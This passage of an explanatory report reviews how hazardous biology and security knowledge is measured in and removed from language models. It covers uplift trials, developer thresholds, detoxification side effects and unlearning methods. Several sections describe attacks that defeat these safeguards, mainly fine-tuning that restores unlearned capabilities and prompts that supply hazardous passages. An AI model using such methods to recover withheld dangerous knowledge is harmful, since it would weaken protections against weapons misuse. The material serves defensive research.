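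Specialists write these questions in technical language, and a specialist can notice when an answer is wrong. A novice may not know what to ask. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology tasks to do on a computer. Novices with language models did better than those with only the internet, and even better than experts. So novices can get good written answers from a model, at least when someone has already set the problem.

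Some newer tests require the model to produce work that nobody has published. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 experiments by seven academics who have not yet released their results, so the model can't have memorised them. With only 21 results, though, one lucky prediction can noticeably change the score. In another test, the model has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design checks on the result. Tests like these are better than WMDP at detecting whether a model can recombine what it knows, but they can't show whether its plans would work with real cells.

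### Testing after further training

All of these tests can miss knowledge that a model still has but no longer uses. Fine-tuning the model on text that could not have taught it the answers can reveal this knowledge. For example, fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of models treated with RMU. If the model still can't answer after such fine-tuning, that is better evidence that the knowledge was removed than any test done before it.

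The result still depends on how hard the testers tried. O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack, which ran for 10,000 steps, with those in ten earlier papers on dual-use biology. Four of the ten stopped after 20 steps or fewer, and the longest ran for 3,000. Anyone who claims that a model resists fine-tuning therefore needs to state the number of steps, the text used and the learning rate.

Testing each attack separately can also miss a weakness. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking stopped models from using a hazardous passage in the prompt, while filtering alone did not. But none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the relevant passage.

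### Trials with people

A trial with people can measure uplift, which is how much better they do a task with a model than without it. Uplift sometimes differs greatly from what the model can do alone. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios, then tried to identify the condition and decide what to do. Language models do very well on medical exams, but participants who used them made no better decisions than those who relied on other methods, such as an online search. Those using a model often didn't know what information to give it, and its replies mixed good advice with bad.

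#### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial of this kind in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

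The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks modelled on reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus (adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease). The researchers stated the goals but gave no protocols, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

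Four people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each of 21 of those steps.

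Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5 percent.

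Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, says that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. That is fair, but the trial could not have detected a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

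n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups, and the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If p₁ is 6.6 percent and models raise it 1.42 times, to 9.4 percent, n is about 1,500. The trial would have needed roughly 20 times as many participants.

It is also unclear whether the trial overstates or understates what would happen outside it. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, while an attacker would have to set one up and obtain the materials. They did each task separately, and the DNA assembly was simpler than in real work. But they had only four hours of training in using language models and could not study at home. Of those with models, 40 percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped them find a problem with their cells. Better use of the models might have raised the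 success rate, but people who used them more did no better at growing cells.

#### Wrong advice from the models

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that they lacked practical skill more than written facts. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another reason in the participants' notebooks and conversations. To assemble the DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from 17 and the right method for joining them, and a model could in principle work out both choices for them.

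In the group with models, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. Some of the others might have failed anyway, so 41 percent is the highest plausible success rate for the hands-on work. The original analysis made hands-on skill seem to be the main obstacle because it counted 56 people as having requested the correct materials, and only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

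Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the 2025 models performed much worse on badly written prompts. The trial is therefore weak evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that leading models could do, and no comparable public trial seems to have reported results for 2026 models.

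The reanalysis also gives some reason to think that removal could work. Novices who got wrong advice from a model often failed before practical skill mattered. If a developer removed the same knowledge from a newer model, its users might fail at the same point, unless they found the answer elsewhere. To test this, researchers could add a third group that uses the treated model.

Such trials are slow and expensive. According to METR, one of whose researchers helped run this one, it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR therefore suggests running trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests, which companies can repeat for every model. This schedule would not help with a model whose parameters are already public.

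### How developers set their thresholds

Developers have to decide before such a trial is possible. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of public notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it could give well-resourced teams a substitute for the very specialised expertise that a new weapon requires.

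Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This is based partly on Anthropic's judgment that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. According to its transparency page, Anthropic later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model with the same protections as Opus 5. Comparing models saves a lot of testing, but an error about the first model carries over to the others. Anthropic had found its decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than those on previous models.

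The thresholds leave room for judgement. According to *Section 2* of the same public notes, Anthropic began to put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds in 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of many of the company's tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons, so decisions made before and after the change may not be comparable. MCNAIR reviewed, as an outside party, the decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, and pointed out that it depends heavily on tests that people have to run. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR could find dated from May 2026. Outsiders can't easily repeat tests that need teams of specialists.

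#### Refusals that look like ignorance

OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical. On October 30, 2026, it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, and classed it as High for biological and chemical risk. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model has the same parameters as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, and had no additional training. It differs in which questions it will answer and who may use it.

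OpenAI gave both versions a test of hazardous biology knowledge and took the commonest of 32 answers to each question.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Correct answers, with refusals counted as wrong | 63.3% | 78.3% |

GPT-Rosalind-6's 15-point lead must come from the different limits on what each version will answer, rather than from greater knowledge of biology, since the two versions have identical parameters. To correct for this, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. For GPT-Rosalind-6 it was 85.0 percent, above the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. The corrected score may be too high, because the model would probably get some of the refused questions wrong, but for a safety decision it is better to overestimate capability than to underestimate it.

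Smaller details of a test matter too. On the same day, OpenAI lowered one of GPT-6 Astra's biology results from 61.6 to 59.2 percent. SecureBio, which ran that test, had let Astra search the web but not the models it was compared with.

#### Scores that overstate the danger

Critics of capability tests object that a high score does not mean someone could make a weapon with the model's help. In the two trials, people benefited much less from the models than the test scores suggested, which supports this objection. OpenAI also says in its card that its tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine a model's ability to cause biological harm. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and time, and few people want to make such a weapon.

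This is a good argument against reading a score as a probability of disaster, but a weaker one against using the score to decide on safeguards. A developer that restricts a model unnecessarily can relax the limits later, though researchers lose some access in the meantime. It can't take back the parameters of a dangerous model once it has released them.

#### Scores that understate it

A high score under fair conditions proves that a model can do the task, but a model that scores low may still be able to do it. It may have refused, misunderstood the format, lacked a tool or received a poor prompt, and users may find better ways to get the answer in the months after release.

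This matters more for a claim of removal than for an ordinary safety test, because the developer is offering the low score as evidence. The developer can strengthen that evidence by running the same tests on the untreated model. If the untreated model does well under the same conditions, the prompts and format are probably adequate, and the treatment explains the difference. The developer then has to check that the treated model isn't merely refusing, and fine-tune it to see whether the score recovers. If the untreated model also does badly, the test can't show that anything was removed.

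## Checking what useful language and knowledge was lost

A removal method can damage useful language or knowledge close to its target. In 2021, two groups found that detoxified models had become worse at handling African-American English and text about minorities. Removing hazardous knowledge has a similar side effect, but in subjects such as virology and computer security.

### Dialect and minorities in the 2021 studies

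*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium. The first trained the model further on non-toxic comments. The second, PPLM, used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations during generation. The third, GeDi, combined the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. All four relied on the same collection of online comments that people had labelled for toxicity.

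"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" measured the perplexity of detoxified versions of GPT-2 on three sets of harmless tweets. The first was in African-American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, the second had the same content in "white-aligned" English, and the third mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM, a detoxification method, raised perplexity 2.1-fold on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on those that mentioned minorities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English for untreated GPT-2, and almost 400 times as high after strong treatment with GeDi, another detoxification method.

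Crowd workers also compared the treated models' continuations with plain GPT-2's, using the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in white-aligned English as prompts. The treated models did consistently worse on African-American English in topic, fluency and style. For example, workers preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic half as often with African-American English prompts as with white-aligned ones.

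Xu and colleagues attribute this loss to the labels in the training data. People unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words like "gay" appear often in the toxic examples. A method that learns from these labels steers the model away from the dialect and these words as well as from abuse.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues found similar damage when they filtered the text before training. They removed documents above a chosen Perspective toxicity score from C4 and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22 percent of the documents. Training on these documents cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.17, but the model predicted web text only about as well as a model less than a third of its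 size trained on unfiltered text.

The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well. Filtering made predictions worse for both, but more so for text about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. They also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for white-aligned tweets.

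#### Human and automatic ratings

Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. On average, the human ratings agreed with Perspective about which treatments reduced toxicity. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2 percent of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5. A developer who kept lowering the score might therefore only make the model write less about gay people.

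The automatic scores also exaggerated a difference between dialects. After filtering, Perspective gave a toxicity probability of 0.22 for African-American English prompts and 0.14 for white-aligned ones. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

#### Later evidence on filters and dialect

Those models are now old, and the filters differ in how much harm they do. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted the mentions of people that each one removed. A list of offensive words removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of the mentions of Western men. Perspective removed between 0.11 and 0.13 percent for every group. Two text-quality filters removed far more, including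 more mentions of men than of women. The study measured only what the filters removed and did not train models on the remaining text.

African-American English is already scarce in training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that it makes up 0.007 to 0.18 percent of documents in major datasets, and research finding that filters remove it disproportionately. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, and all six favored standard English when continuing African-American English text. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of them favored "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

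This bias may not come from detoxification, since scarce training text could also produce it. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) even provides some evidence against blaming safety training. It compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored version, and the uncensored one changed its style of response more when users wrote in African-American English. The 2021 studies are better evidence about the effect of detoxification because they compared treated models with untreated ones.

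### How an average can hide a loss

Welbl and colleagues proved that a model's prediction error can hardly change even when a filter on its output almost silences a subject. Suppose the filter accepts any text x with a probability of at least ε, and the program keeps sampling until it accepts one. If p(x) is the model's original probability of writing x, its new probability is at least ε × p(x). For a text of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most

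−(ln ε) / n

If the filter rejects 99 out of 100 texts about female actors, ε is 0.01. The loss on a 100-token text about an actress then rises by at most 0.046, or less than 5 percent in perplexity. A small rise in loss is therefore weak evidence that a model still writes about a group as often as before.

Average scores on general exams also hide the loss of a technical subject, so RMU's small effect on average MMLU scores doesn't rule out a large loss in one subject. Li, Pan and colleagues reported losses by subject for CUT, their first version of the method, so RMU's exact losses may differ.

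| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B before and after CUT | Yi-34B before and after CUT |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 58.5%, 57.0% | 72.9%, 69.0% |
| College biology | 65.3%, 64.6% | 88.2%, 81.9% |
| Virology | 52.4%, 22.9% | 56.6%, 27.7% |
| College computer science | 50.0%, 47.0% | 67.0%, 52.0% |
| Computer security | 63.0%, 50.0% | 84.0%, 46.0% |

Both models' scores on MMLU's virology questions fell to about chance, even though the questions are introductory. Zephyr lost 29.5 points in virology, but that would lower its MMLU average by only half a point if all 57 subjects counted equally.

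The choice of retain set contributed to the damage. Li, Pan and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers as examples of what the model should keep, but the method worked better with general Wikipedia text. They suggest that training on a retain set too similar to the forget set can teach the model the hazardous subject again.

They also tried to remove three ordinary subjects from Zephyr. Removing physics hardly affected the mathematics score, which fell from 34.6 to 33.5 percent. Removing law cut the jurisprudence score from 71.3 to 32.4 percent, and removing economics cut the econometrics score from 45.6 to 36.8 percent. The damage to a neighbouring subject therefore has to be measured for each target.

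Some checks leave out the subjects closest to the removed knowledge. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) tested a method for removing hazardous biology knowledge and measured retained knowledge with 725 questions on history, geography, human aging and computer science. A model could lose most of its knowledge of ordinary virology and still do well on these questions.

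Unlearning can also change behaviour unrelated to the knowledge being removed. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random direction with one representing truthfulness, and the treated models did better on TruthfulQA. This improvement was deliberate, but it suggests that a random direction could change a model's behaviour in unplanned ways.

### Why better labels solve only part of the problem

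A filter that removes a harmless tweet written in African-American English makes a mistake that a perfect toxicity classifier would not. Perspective's even removal rates in the Common Crawl samples suggest that choosing a filter carefully can already avoid some of these mistakes.

A perfect classifier for hazardous biology would still remove facts that researchers need, because the same sentence can help one reader develop a vaccine and another develop a weapon. Li, Pan and colleagues faced this problem with viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells. They included 345 questions on viral vectors in the first version of WMDP because they judged that the public would gain little from such knowledge, though they acknowledged its significant benefits for gene therapy.

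This contrast has exceptions. People sometimes reclaim a slur and use it harmlessly within their own group, so whether a word is toxic can depend on who says it. And many losses in biology are errors, as when document filters remove ordinary biology along with medicine, or when a developer deletes harmless facts to stop a model from deriving hazardous ones. Better labels and methods can reduce those errors, but someone must still decide who should have a fact with both good and bad uses.

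Existing unlearning methods are poor at separating harmful from harmless uses of a concept, even when a model could tell them apart by reading the question. Kale and Harris tested four methods, including RMU, on four models using *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark that puts the same concept in harmful and harmless settings. RMU was among the most balanced, but no method cleanly separated the two kinds of use. Results depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. In Llama 3.1 8B, encryption was among the easier concepts to separate and automation among the harder ones.

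### Protecting harmless questions next to the target

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to directly protect harmless questions that closely resemble hazardous ones, whereas most methods protect general text such as Wikipedia. For example, asking how to check a security patch is harmless but closely resembles asking how to exploit the flaw it fixes.

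1. Run 2,076 harmless questions from *ConceptGuard* through the model. In each layer that will change, record the activation h that enters the layer for every token.
2. Average these to get K = (1/N) Σ h hᵀ, where N is the number of tokens.
3. Find the directions in which the activations are largest (the leading eigenvectors of K). Keep enough of them to account for 95 percent of the activations' average squared length, and put them in the columns of a matrix V.
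4. Calculate P = I − VVᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying an activation by P removes its component along the protected directions.
5. Train the model to predict hacking text worse, but apply each change in the parameters, ΔW, only to Ph.

If W is the layer's original matrix, the new layer computes

(W + ΔW P) h

When h lies entirely within the protected directions, Ph is zero and the layer's output stays the same. In the layers that Ronchetti changed, the protected directions took up only 8 percent of the dimensions on average, which seems to leave plenty of room for unlearning.

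However, hazardous activations may also lie mostly in the protected part. In two dimensions, suppose harmless activations point along (1, 0) and a hazardous one is (3, 1). P turns the hazardous one into (0, 1), which has a tenth of the original squared length. The more closely the harmless and hazardous uses resemble each other, the less the method can act on the hazardous one. Protection is also incomplete, because the method can still affect the remaining 5 percent of the harmless activations' squared length.

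#### Results on four small models

The table shows each model before and after the treatment.

| Model | Hazardous questions answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5%, 3.9% | 49.3%, 48.0% | 73.9%, 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6%, 23.3% | 41.1%, 40.6% | 57.1%, 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8%, 99.6% | 42.7%, 42.1% | 58.0%, 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0%, 66.9% | 38.4%, 28.1% | 52.4%, 32.3% |

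Qwen refused many more hazardous questions but kept nearly all its cybersecurity knowledge. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusing and does not erase the facts. SmolLM3 hardly ever refused before or after the treatment. Granite was the only model that lost much cybersecurity knowledge, and it also lost about three quarters of its margin over random guessing on MMLU.

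All four models still answered at least 99.8 percent of the harmless test questions, but Ronchetti counted any answer as a success, correct or not. Granite passed this test after losing most of its general knowledge, and a version of Qwen trained without the protection passed it too. The result shows that the models did not start refusing harmless questions, but it does not show that they could still answer them correctly.

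Qwen's apparent resistance to further training is also hard to interpret. Its cybersecurity score did not recover during 100 steps of fine-tuning on hacking text, but there was little to recover, because the treatment had lowered it by only about 1.2 points (24 of 1,987 questions). Ronchetti did not compare the method with RMU, so its advantage over existing methods is unproven. It would be better to reword the harmless questions so that their answers can be checked, then compare accuracy before and after treatment.

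### What defenders could lose

In computer security, attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues give the example of anomaly detection, the spotting of unusual activity on a network. An attacker can use it to disguise an intrusion as normal traffic, while a power grid operator can use it to notice the intrusion. They expect removal to do less harm in some parts of biology, because a model can probably forget the history of weapons programmes without becoming much worse at helping to develop countermeasures. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the damage.

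Removing hazardous knowledge may also make a model worse at recognising danger, as filtering toxic text from training data made models worse at recognising insults. A model without knowledge of virology might notice that a request concerns viruses but miss the detail that makes it dangerous. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models had similar trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. A company could screen requests with a fuller model on its own servers, but someone who downloads the filtered model would not have that protection.

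### Fuller access for approved users

If the right decision depends on who is asking, a developer can give approved users a model that retains more knowledge than the public one, as Li, Pan and colleagues propose. The developer would have to verify each user's identity and intentions. OpenAI already gives approved organisations fuller answers through GPT-Rosalind-6, but only by relaxing refusals.

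Checking intentions is difficult. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 10 of them want to cause harm. A check that catches 90 percent of those 10 and wrongly rejects 5 percent of everyone else would admit one dangerous user and turn away about 500 honest ones. Independent researchers and small laboratories would probably find it hardest to prove that they qualify. An approved user could also lose a password or misuse the access later, so the developer would have to keep monitoring approved accounts.

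Whether a second model requires more training depends on the removal method. With unlearning, the developer already has the fuller model, because it is the original. With pretraining filtering, the developer must either pretrain a second model or train the filtered one further on the missing text. In both cases, the developer has to test and secure two models, and anyone who stole the fuller model's parameters would bypass all the access checks.

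A developer could avoid the need for a second model by keeping the hazardous papers in a separate database that the model can search only for approved users. This could work because a filtered model can still answer questions about a passage in its prompt. The developer could grant access to one subject at a time, record each search and withdraw a document without retraining the model.

But a researcher would depend on the search finding the right paper, and a model that was never trained on virology may be poor at diagnosing a failed experiment even when given that paper. The database would also gather the most hazardous documents in one place, where a thief could take them all at once. Many of those papers are public, so an unapproved user who found one could paste it into the ordinary model.
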